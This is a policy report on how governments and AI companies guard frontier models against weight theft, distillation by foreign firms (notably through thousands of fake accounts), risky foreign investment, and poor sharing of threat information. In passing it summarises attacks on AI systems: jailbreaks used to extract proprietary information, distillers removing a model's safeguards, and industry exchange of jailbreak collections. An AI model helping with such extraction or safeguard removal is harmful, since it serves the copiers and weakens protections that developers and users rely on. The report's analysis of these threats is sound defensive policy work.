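The laws differ most on whether a company must report a theft. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days of learning of it. California also requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but counts the theft of weights as one only if it results in death or injury. A foreign state that stole a model and studied it in secret would not normally cause either. An American signatory could therefore have to report a theft to the AI Office but not to California, although listed companies may also have to disclose a serious breach to their investors.

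New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, but with a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Congress may still change both laws. According to Lau and colleagues, a new draft of the federal FRONTIER Act would override only weaker state laws and would expand incident reporting. Its Republican co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

### Remedies against foreign copiers

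Trade-secret law works best against insiders such as Ding, who copied documents that Google had kept confidential. It is harder to apply to distillation, because the developer willingly sends its model's answers to customers, and federal trade-secret law allows people to work out how a product was made by studying it. But misrepresentation can make the same conduct unlawful, so a developer's best argument is probably that the copier used false accounts. No American court appears to have settled the question.

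Developers can also rely on their terms of use, which usually forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers. These terms let developers close accounts, but winning damages is much harder. The developer would have to find out who was behind the reseller and then collect the money, probably from a company with few assets in the United States. The White House concluded in its April memo on distillation that existing computer-fraud and trade-secret law is inadequate against copying on this scale, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026).

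One of the government's heavier tools is the Entity List, which cuts a company off from American technology unless BIS grants a licence. In April a House committee report called for officials to consider listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and to refer distillation cases for possible prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Z.AI's case suggests that a listing would not be enough. The Commerce Department listed the company, formerly called Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping China's military modernisation, and twenty months later the NSA, CISA and FBI accused it of distillation. A listing restricts what suppliers may send to a company, but it does not clearly cover a model's answers and does not help identify a customer who uses a false name.

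The president can also impose sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows him to freeze a foreign company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions in July 2026, saying officials had found "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. Fedasiuk thinks the US government already has the legal powers it needs. A 2022 law directs the president to sanction foreigners who commit significant thefts of American trade secrets, but it helps against distillation only if distillation counts as trade-secret theft, which is uncertain.

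### The bill on model theft

H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would avoid this problem by defining a new kind of conduct, the "model extraction attack". As introduced on 15 April, the bill applies the term to anyone who extracts a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to build or improve another model, and who does at least one of the following:

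- gets round access controls, identity checks or regional limits;
- uses false or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model in this way.

Officials could infer the purpose from evidence such as the number of queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match between the queries and another model's development schedule. The State Department would have 180 days to identify foreign attackers and the networks that sell them accounts, and would publish a list of the attackers. A committee of officials would vote on whether to add such companies to the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property. The penalties would apply only to foreign persons, so the bill would not affect, for example, xAI's use of OpenAI's outputs.

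Supporters say the bill would complement chip controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, argues that China gets around those controls by distilling American models instead of training its own. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) supports the wording that the president "may" impose sanctions, because this discretion would let him offer to withhold them if a company stops distilling. It also predicts that the public findings will show how much individual Chinese laboratories depend on distillation.

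The main objection is that the definition treats a breach of a company's terms as enough by itself, so a private contract that the developer can rewrite at any time would help determine whom the government may sanction. 何 reports proposals to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and to publish a summary of the evidence for each accusation. Both changes seem sensible, given how much of the evidence comes from competitors. The drawback is that a company could still train on conversations bought from legitimate customers without being called an attacker.

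Sanctions would also affect American businesses. Just Security expects that cloud providers would have to screen more of their customers, and that companies with products built on Chinese models with published weights would face hard questions. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would penalize very few additional people and companies and cost $35 million through 2031. But this is an estimate of federal spending and revenue, and the threat of penalties can change behaviour even if no one is fined.

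The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 on 22 April (The Lobby News, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*). Just Security wrote that the bill might become part of the defence bill, but Eastland's December article names only three chip measures that leaders had agreed to include. Unless H.R. 8283 passes in some form before this Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have NIST write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

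### The Singapore subsidiaries

In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of companies it links to the Chinese military. Both American companies confirmed the sales, which were legal, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*.

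A seller needs a licence to supply American chips for advanced AI to Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in China, but needs none to sell it access to a model that runs on those chips. No export rule covers ordinary access to a model, so the parent's location makes no difference. The 1260H list does not forbid American companies to sell to the firms on it. It restricts what the Pentagon buys, as the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, explains.

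AI developers have had to set their own policies on access. OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it believes it can monitor them and enforce its safeguards. It told a newspaper that nationality alone should not decide access. Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and the foreign companies they own.

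If the developers are right, neither OpenAI's policy of allowing Alibaba access nor Anthropic's ban has kept Alibaba from misusing their models. OpenAI suspended Alibaba-linked users of its API in June over suspected distillation and reported them to the government. Anthropic told Congress that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges with Claude. A ban can thus lead a determined customer to hide its use, which makes it harder to monitor. But OpenAI's policy gave Alibaba lawful access to its models until OpenAI suspected distillation, and a customer can benefit from a model without distilling it.

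Congress could close this gap by applying the ultimate-parent test for chips to the most capable models. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants to keep these models from Chinese firms wherever those firms log in. The Atlantic Council warns that lists of countries and companies soon go out of date, as they did with spyware. After export controls restricted the Israeli spyware company QuaDream, it set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The Atlantic Council would require resellers and business customers to disclose their real owners. This would work well against a subsidiary that trades openly under its parent's name, but less well against a network of people who lie about their identities.

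### Gaps that better laws could close

Several other gaps result from choices lawmakers could change. California could require companies to report any theft of weights, even if nobody is hurt. Congress could set a minimum level of security for the most capable models, put their weights back on the control list, and decide when distillation becomes unlawful. None of this requires a new kind of law. The EU already requires adequate security, and BIS has written a control-list entry for weights.

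Setting the minimum would be the hardest part, because a detailed standard soon goes out of date and a general one leaves the company to decide how much is enough. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by putting the general duty in the statute and letting a regulator revise the details, much as the EU has done with the Code.

### Limits that better drafting would not remove

Some threat information has to stay secret. An intelligence agency may know that foreign hackers are using a flaw in one kind of network equipment, but could lose its source if it published a rule telling AI companies to replace that equipment. A law could instead require companies to employ staff with security clearances who can receive classified warnings, and to act on those warnings, as some defence contractors already must. An official would still have to decide which companies to warn and what to tell them.

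Lawmaking is also slow compared with AI development. About six weeks passed between the release of Claude Fable 5 and the public accusation that Moonshot had copied it. H.R. 8283 would give officials 180 days after enactment just to identify the attackers, and its supporters have already spent more than seven months trying to pass it. However, a broad law, once in force, allows officials to act quickly. In June the Commerce Department used existing powers to give Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users. This example supports passing laws before a crisis, but it offers less support for relying on general rules, because the department acted so quickly by giving an order to one company.

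Many attackers are beyond the reach of American courts. A judge in California cannot easily make an engineer in Hangzhou hand over training records, and China is unlikely to extradite him. Regulation can still bind the people and companies he depends on, such as cloud providers, resellers and banks. A duty to secure weights also protects them wherever the attacker lives, which is probably the strongest reply defenders of regulation have. That duty helps less once others have obtained a capability. Just Security cites research suggesting that other Chinese laboratories pick up distilled capabilities from published techniques and models that anyone can download. Blacklisting whoever first copied the capability would not remove those models from circulation.

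## How do governments keep foreign investors from acquiring AI technology?

A foreign company can also obtain AI technology legally, by investing in the company that developed it. Governments guard against this through investment screening, in which they review foreign investments and takeovers for national security risks. Officials examine each deal separately and sometimes approve it on conditions that they enforce for years.

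### What an investor can gain

A buyer with full control of an AI developer can order it to hand over its weights, code and research records, or to move the work abroad. An investor with a small stake can also learn a lot. If the investor has a seat on the board, its director receives board papers, which may describe the next model, its training budget and the problems delaying it. An investor without a seat can negotiate information rights, which are contractual rights to see certain documents or question staff.

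A company can also hire the people who built the technology. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, without buying the company. It paid Inflection a reported $650 million, largely for a licence to its models. A screening authority might struggle to stop a foreign firm from doing the same, because screening laws generally apply to acquisitions of a business or its assets, and employees are free to change jobs.

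Owners may also move a company to another country before they sell it, hoping their home government can then no longer object. The Chinese founders of the AI start-up Manus moved it to Singapore before selling it to Meta.

### A US review from start to finish

If a foreign technology group wants to buy 15% of an American AI developer and appoint a director, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) may review the deal. The Treasury chairs the committee, whose members include the departments of Defense, Commerce and Homeland Security. CFIUS can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. It can also review a smaller stake in a company that deals with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, only if the investor gains a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important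 decisions.

Most filings are voluntary. Companies file mainly because approval normally protects a deal from later review. The committee can review a deal it has not approved at any time, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026). In July 2025 the president ordered a Chinese company to sell Jupiter Systems, an American maker of video displays, about five years after the company had bought it. Officials also look for unreported deals. In 2025 they identified thousands of possible cases, opened formal inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine, according to CFIUS's 2025 annual report.

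The group and the developer can submit a short declaration, which CFIUS must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. Officials then assess whether the investor has the intent and ability to do harm, what weaknesses in the American company it could exploit, and how serious the consequences would be. In this example, they might find that a foreign state owns part of the group, that the developer's directors see detailed technical plans, and that those plans cover an unreleased model with advanced hacking skills. If officials need more time, they can open an investigation that lasts up to 45 more days.

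If officials believe conditions on a deal would address the risk, they negotiate a mitigation agreement, a binding contract between the companies and the government. CFIUS cleared 15 of the notices filed in 2025, about 7%, after making such agreements. Its report gives examples of the terms, which might affect an AI developer as follows.

| Term | What it might mean for an AI developer |
|---|---|
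| Limits on sharing intellectual property and technical information | The investor never receives weights, training code or unpublished results |
| Separate computer networks and restricted access | The investor's staff cannot reach the computers that train and store models |
| A security officer, director or board observer approved by the government | Someone officials trust attends board meetings and reports problems |
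| Government consent to new data storage locations | The developer asks before it stores weights in another data centre |
| Advance approval of visits by foreign nationals | The investor's engineers cannot tour the laboratory unannounced |
| Government approval before the investor gains more shares or rights | The investor may need permission to join the next funding round |

Some of these terms, such as the approved directors, resemble the rules for foreign-owned defence contractors.

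The developer continues to deal with the government long after the deal closes. At least one agency monitors each agreement and can demand regular reports, order outside audits and inspect the company. On site visits, officials interview executives and staff and check records and access controls. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and its agencies had made 40 site visits that year. That is about one visit for every six agreements, so officials must rely heavily on what companies and auditors tell them. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* gives 79 visits and five civil penalties for 2024. A lapse in government funding in the autumn of 2025, which suspended CFIUS's deadlines, may explain some of the drop in visits.

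If CFIUS thinks no conditions would be enough, the companies can abandon the deal. If they don't, CFIUS may refer the case to the president, who has 15 days to decide whether to block the deal or, if it has already closed, order the buyer to sell. Two of the notices filed in 2025 ended in such orders. Companies may still negotiate an approval after a block. President Biden blocked Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel in January 2025, and the Trump administration approved it five months later under an agreement that gave the government a "golden share", with a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters.

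Officials have been relying less on mitigation. According to the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), CFIUS required it for about 15% of notices in 2023 and 8% in 2024. Dechert notes that the decline began before February 2025, when the White House said it wanted to stop using open-ended agreements for investors from foreign adversaries. Avoiding such agreements makes sense for AI because, if a hostile state's company owned part of a developer, officials would have to check indefinitely that the company wasn't learning sensitive information.

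### Compulsory notification in Britain

Britain's National Security and Investment Act requires buyers to notify the government of certain acquisitions in 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including AI. Any buyer, British or foreign, must wait for approval before acquiring more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that does certain kinds of AI work. A deal completed without approval is void. The buyer also risks a penalty of up to £10 million or 5% of turnover, whichever is higher, although White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026) reports that the government has never imposed one for failure to notify.

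The government has 30 working days to clear a notified deal or call it in for a detailed review. It can also call in deals that nobody notified, normally for up to five years after they close, whereas American officials face no time limit. In the year to March 2026 it received 1,324 notifications and called in 60 deals. Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom Government Publishes the Fifth Annual Report* (2026) gives AI's share of the call-ins:

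| Year to March | Deals called in | Share linked to AI | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 41 | 15% | 6 |
| 2025 | 56 | 21% | 12 |
| 2026 | 60 | 7% | 4 |

AI does not appear in Baker McKenzie's breakdown of the nine final orders, which impose conditions on a deal or block it. Most AI deals that the government examined closely the year before also seem to have gone ahead without restrictions. According to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025), about ten of the 35 reviews that ended without an order that year (29%) involved AI.

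The latest fall may be chance, because there are so few cases. A narrower definition of AI does not explain it, because the government announced one only in March 2026 and had not yet brought it into force. The UK government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026) would require notification only for companies that create or modify AI systems, and would exempt most companies that just use them. This would let officials spend more time on developers.

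Although British and foreign buyers must follow the same notification rules, officials treat Chinese investors with more suspicion. Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026) notes that Chinese investors were involved in 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins. The one deal the government blocked that year was a joint venture between a Chinese materials company and Versarien, a British graphene firm.

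### Microsoft's investment in G42

American officials have obtained similar conditions when an American company invested abroad. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. CFIUS had no obvious role because no foreign investor was buying into an American business. But G42 would gain access to American AI technology, and officials worried that the technology could reach China through G42's ties to Chinese companies such as Huawei.

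The two companies therefore gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances in what they called a binding agreement. The *New York Times* reported that the US government had helped negotiate the terms, which included removing Chinese equipment from G42's operations. A month later, Smith told Reuters that G42 could face financial penalties for breaking its commitments, and that Microsoft could take it to arbitration in London. The US government thus relied partly on Microsoft to enforce commitments that protected national security, even though Microsoft had a commercial interest in staying on good terms with G42.

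Officials also had more direct influence, because Microsoft needed export licences to send advanced chips to the Emirates. Microsoft says it had licences by November 2025 for chips equivalent to about 82,000 Nvidia A100 processors. Each application gave officials another chance to examine the arrangement and change the terms. The deal shows that a foreign company may give up Chinese suppliers in return for American technology. Outsiders cannot easily tell how well G42 has protected that technology, because the agreement does not appear to be public.

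### How China undid Meta's purchase of Manus

China has used similar powers to keep its own technology from an American buyer. The start-up Butterfly Effect, founded in 2022, developed Manus, an AI agent that can browse the internet and write reports. The company had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. After a funding round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, it moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore in 2025 and laid off staff in China. In December Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

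Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, describes Chinese founders' moves to Singapore as "Singapore-washing". The founders hoped that a base there would free them from both Beijing's control and American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies.

In January 2026 Chinese regulators began to review Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus, including whether it broke export-control and technology-transfer laws. In March the authorities stopped two Manus co-founders from leaving China. A month later the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, ordered Meta and Manus to reverse the completed purchase, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. Meta said the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", as ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China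 orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026) reports.

A person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that, because a completed purchase is hard to undo, the order was mainly a warning against similar deals and a way to gain leverage before a summit with President Trump. But on 11 August Manus announced that it was becoming independent again. It told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the acquisition on 29 December, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the state-run *China Daily*, called this a rare reversal of a major cross-border technology deal.

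Manus's move to Singapore did not protect the deal, perhaps because two founders were still within reach of the Chinese authorities. Reversing the deal could not take back everything Meta had gained, because Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its products and its engineers would remember what they had learned. China would have protected the technology better by stopping the sale before it closed.

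### Minority stakes and Gulf money

CFIUS has no power over a foreign investor that takes a minority stake without a board seat, access to technical information or a say in decisions. Such an investor can still have influence if the developer hopes it will help pay for the next model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged this in a memo to staff that *Wired* published in July 2025. He wanted to raise money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar to help Anthropic stay at the frontier, because the region had $100 billion or more to invest. He preferred purely financial stakes but admitted that the prospect of further investment could give the investors some "soft power". In September, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic.

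Abu Dhabi has invested in several American developers through MGX, a fund whose founding partners include G42. MGX took part in funding rounds for OpenAI and xAI in 2024. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser, has chaired both MGX and G42. Outsiders can't tell whether CFIUS reviewed MGX's investments or set conditions, because the law generally requires the committee to keep even the existence of a filing secret.

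Even some stakes that come with a board seat might escape review. The American definition of critical technology depends largely on export-control lists, which no longer have an entry for model weights. A developer may still be covered because of its other technology or the personal data it holds, but Congress could remove the doubt by naming frontier AI in the law. In Britain, an investor can buy 24% of an AI developer without having to notify anyone, although the government can call in the deal for review if the stake gives the investor material influence.

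### The cost of screening and the case for openness

Screening can hurt companies that urgently need money. The British government took a median of 11 working days in the latest year to accept a compulsory notification, before the 30-day review began. A start-up running out of cash may have to accept a worse offer from a domestic investor instead. Mitigation adds the expense of audits, security staff and separate networks, which a large developer can afford more easily than a small one. The official figures also miss deals that investors never attempt. The law firm Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) suggests that reluctance to try risky deals may help explain Britain's record-low rate of intervention.

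Allied investors can provide money and computing power that a developer cannot find at home. Google bought DeepMind, Britain's leading AI laboratory, in 2014, before Britain had its current screening law. DeepMind gained resources that few British investors could have matched, but an American company has controlled its technology ever since. British or Japanese money is usually less risky for the United States to accept, because those governments have their own reasons to keep the technology from China. The U.S. Treasury is now testing a faster process for investors from friendly countries, who give officials detailed information about themselves before proposing a deal.

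Supporters of Gulf investment add that if American companies turn the money away, Gulf states may put it into Chinese AI instead. G42's promise to remove Chinese equipment suggests that this competition can work in America's favour. But the threat is easy to exaggerate, because Gulf investors also want American chips and models, and China cannot yet offer equally good ones. The case for accepting the investment is strongest when the investor wants only a financial return, because officials can check its rights by reading the contract. If it also wants chips or models in its own country, American officials must keep checking what happens in data centres there, which their inspectors can enter only with the host's permission.

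## How do governments and AI companies share threat information?

Officials who screen investments learn who wants to own part of an AI company, but they learn much less about who is trying to hack it or copy its models, because most of that evidence is in the company's own logs. The company may not know who is behind a suspicious account, but an intelligence agency sometimes does.

### What each side knows

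An AI company can see which accounts use its models, what they ask, how they pay and which network addresses they connect from. It can also see attempts to break into its internal systems. An intelligence agency may have intercepted a message in which a foreign official asks for a particular model, or know that a certain trading company buys for a foreign military. It may also know that the hackers now probing the AI company's network breached a chip designer last month.

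Suppose a developer notices eighty new accounts that send programming tasks day and night. They could belong to a software company that has just hired many people. An agency that knows the paying customer is a front could settle the question by telling the developer. But the agency may not know that the front is using this developer, and the developer has no particular reason to ask about that customer.

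Large technology companies can fill part of this gap. Microsoft tracks many state-backed hacking groups because they attack its customers, and CSET cites Microsoft's work with OpenAI as an example of what companies can learn. In February 2024 the two companies announced that OpenAI had closed accounts that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used, mostly for research, translation and simple coding help.

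### From an intelligence report to a company

An NSA analyst might learn from an intercepted call that foreign hackers are posing as recruiters and sending AI engineers coding tests that contain malware. The analyst's report would be classified because releasing it would show the hackers that the NSA can listen to them.

The NSA could declassify an extract. Analysts often put the useful facts in a separate passage, traditionally below a "tear line", so that they can release it without the rest. The extract might name the fake recruiting firms and include a digital fingerprint of the file, but not mention the call. The FBI or CISA would then send it to AI companies, whose security staff could block the file and search for it on employees' computers.

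Officials could also brief a company employee who has a security clearance. She might learn which foreign intelligence service is responsible and which research team it wants to reach, and so judge how much effort the threat deserves. But she couldn't repeat this to colleagues without clearances, so she and the officials would have to agree on what she may ask those colleagues to do. They would probably check files from recruiters without asking why, but would be less willing to drop an important supplier without an explanation.

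The company can help the NSA by reporting what it finds. If it reports that the file is already on three computers, the NSA learns that the hackers have got further than it thought at the time of the call.

Unclassified warnings often carry a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. The sender chooses the label, and recipients follow it mainly because they want to keep receiving information.

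| Label | Who may see the information | What an AI company might receive under it |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The name of an employee whom investigators suspect |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | A weakness that hackers found in the company's network |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it | Hostile network addresses that business customers should also block |
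| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | Signs that help several developers recognise the same reseller |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The September 2026 advisory on distillation |

The NSA, CISA and FBI marked their advisory TLP:CLEAR, so anyone could read it, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Publishing it warned every American developer at once, even small ones without government contacts, but also showed distillers which signs of suspicious use to avoid. The agencies may have given developers more detailed evidence privately.

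### From a company to the government

A company that detects an attack has to decide whether to report it, and to whom. When Anthropic discovered the Chinese espionage campaign in September 2025, it informed the affected organisations and worked with the authorities while closing the hackers' accounts. The FBI can investigate such a case as a crime, CISA can warn other organisations, and CAISI has the most expertise in the models. Companies can also go to Congress or the public, as OpenAI and Anthropic did over distillation.

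The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides the main legal protection for sharing threat information. Sharing is voluntary, and the Act shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or each other (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The Act calls these signs "cyber threat indicators", and they include hostile network addresses and methods of defeating a security control.

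A company that reports to the government normally gets the protection only if it sends the indicators through a system that CISA runs. It must first remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. CISA passes the indicators to other agencies, including the departments of Justice, Defense and Commerce. These agencies can use the indicators to defend networks and to investigate certain crimes, such as espionage and trade-secret theft, but generally not to regulate the company's lawful activities. The public can't obtain the indicators through freedom-of-information requests.

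Limits on how officials use shared information matter to AI developers because some agencies that receive it also have power over developers. The Commerce Department, for example, cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. H.R. 8283, the bill on model theft, would create another voluntary and confidential channel for developers to report distillation. An amendment moved responsibility for identifying attackers from the State Department to Commerce, which would also receive the reports. In *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) warns that the bill does not expressly allow Commerce to share this information with other agencies. Without that sharing, officials deciding on sanctions might not see a developer's best evidence.

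### Why OpenAI did not tell the FBI

A hacker got into OpenAI's staff forum in early 2023. Executives thought no foreign government was involved, so they saw no threat to national security and did not tell the FBI. According to the *New York Times*, they did not announce the intrusion publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

OpenAI's executives based their decision on a judgment about the hacker that may have been right. But the FBI was better placed to check it, because it could compare the methods and network addresses with those in other cases. A company that waits for proof of a foreign government's involvement may never report an attack by a capable intelligence service, since such a service tries to look like someone else.

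Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI after the intrusion, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024, saying he had leaked information, but he said the firing was politically motivated. The company disputed his description of its security.

A 2022 law may eventually give companies less choice about reporting incidents. It will require organisations in critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, once CISA publishes its final rules. The agency missed deadlines in October 2025 and May 2026 and had still not published the rules in late September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026). The draft rules would cover larger organisations in 16 sectors, including information technology, so they would probably apply to the main AI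 developers. Those developers would have to report an intrusion like OpenAI's only if CISA considered the loss of confidential information serious enough.

### The April 2026 memo on distillation

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, sent federal departments a memo on distillation. Asia Times reported that he wrote that foreign entities, mostly in China, were using tens of thousands of proxy accounts to extract capabilities from American models, and jailbreaks to expose proprietary information. He acknowledged that the resulting models did not match the originals' full performance but could do about as well on selected benchmarks at lower cost. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) says he also alleged that distillers could remove security protections and mechanisms meant to keep a model's answers truthful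 and ideologically neutral.

The memo did not name any companies, according to Defense One (2026), although Anthropic had named three in February. The Next Web points out that it was only a policy statement and that the White House announced no sanctions with it. But Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called it the first major American response to US AI companies' complaints. The memo promised those companies four things.

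| What the memo promised | What has visibly followed |
|---|---|
| Share information about the distillers and their tactics | The September advisory named six Chinese companies and described their methods |
| Help American companies coordinate their defences | The advisory urged them to share intelligence, but the antitrust authorities do not appear to have clarified what they may exchange |
| Develop best practices with industry | The advisory recommended ways to detect distillers and make answers less useful to them |
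| Explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable | The State Department warned other governments and Beijing, and the Treasury threatened sanctions, but no penalties for distillation appear to have followed |

According to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats the day after the memo to raise the matter with foreign governments. The public advisory took four and a half months. In June, President Trump also directed the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

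IAPS criticised the memo for not specifying which legal powers the government would use against distillers. Without legal penalties, companies can still block distillers' accounts, but the distillers can open new ones. According to Axios, Kratsios argued that developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in their models as detection improves. That doubt would deter them only if providers degraded or withheld answers often enough for the developers to notice.

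### The Frontier Model Forum

AI companies also share information without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary agreement for exchanging three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes:

- flaws in models and their safeguards, including collections of jailbreaks;
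- attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them, including details of suspected attackers;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

The Forum says that its members have shared such information and used it to make their models safer, but its update gives no numbers or specific cases. It also says it may create more channels to governments, so information shared between members does not necessarily reach the FBI or CISA. CSET has suggested that the Forum could become a single point of contact for national security agencies, so that companies would not have to deal with each agency separately. A Senate working group considered a more ambitious version, an AI-focused information sharing and analysis centre like those that banks and power companies have.

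In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment (The Star's version, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China*, 2026). The three companies are competitors, but Chinese imitators threaten all of them. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs American laboratories billions of dollars in profit each year.

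If one reseller opens forty accounts with each of three developers, the developers can trace all 120 to the same customer by comparing payment details or distinctive wording in the requests. They would miss any accounts at companies outside the arrangement. For example, the September advisory lists xAI's Grok among the targets, but xAI was not a Forum member when the agreement began. The Forum plans to try sharing information with nonmember frontier developers.

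### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals. If three leading developers agreed not to serve a certain company, it could accuse them of an illegal boycott. They would run less risk if they exchanged only technical signs of fraud and each decided separately whom to block. Courts would usually weigh any harm to competition against the benefits. According to Just Security, narrow cooperation against distillation would probably pass this test, but cautious company lawyers will probably keep limiting it until the government gives clearer guidance. It cites Bloomberg's finding that the companies' cooperation remains limited because of this uncertainty.

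In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar worry by saying that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress then wrote an antitrust exemption into the 2015 Act. The Law Reform Institute has asked the two agencies for a similar statement on distillation.

It is unclear how far the existing exemption covers distillation. The Act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms of use. That exclusion might apply to a distiller who subscribes under his real name and trains on the answers, but using fake identities or trying to get around safeguards looks more like an attack on a security control. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions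 arguably cover much of what AI requires, though he would still add distillation.

A broad exemption could hurt competition. Developers could use shared lists of suspected distillers to shut out a legitimate start-up whose products threaten their own, and the start-up might never learn why providers had refused it. IAPS therefore wants officials to study the legal barriers first and design any solution narrowly. Official guidance that lets companies share technical warnings but leaves each to choose its own customers would remove much of the uncertainty at little risk.

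### A law on short extensions

The 2015 Act's protections expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since renewed them for short periods and let them lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap budget in September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In early December congressional negotiators were discussing another stopgap that would run into late March (The Ritz Herald, *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue*, 2026), which could extend the Act again.

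Members of both parties support a long renewal of the Act. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment forbidding the government to pressure companies to restrict speech. He objects to officials' contacts with social media companies under the previous administration. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, says Paul is confusing the Act with CISA, the agency that shares its initials. The Act does not give officials power to remove posts, so blocking its renewal is an indirect way to address Paul's complaint. But his concern applies to AI too, because an official who warns a developer about foreign hackers could use the same relationship to complain about a model's political answers.

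Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing during the dispute, which suggests that established partners don't depend heavily on the Act from day to day. But he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. That matters more for AI developers because many of their arrangements are recent.

The House has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders in November to keep that provision in the final bill. Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text to give Congress time to adapt it to AI.

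### Clearances and customer privacy

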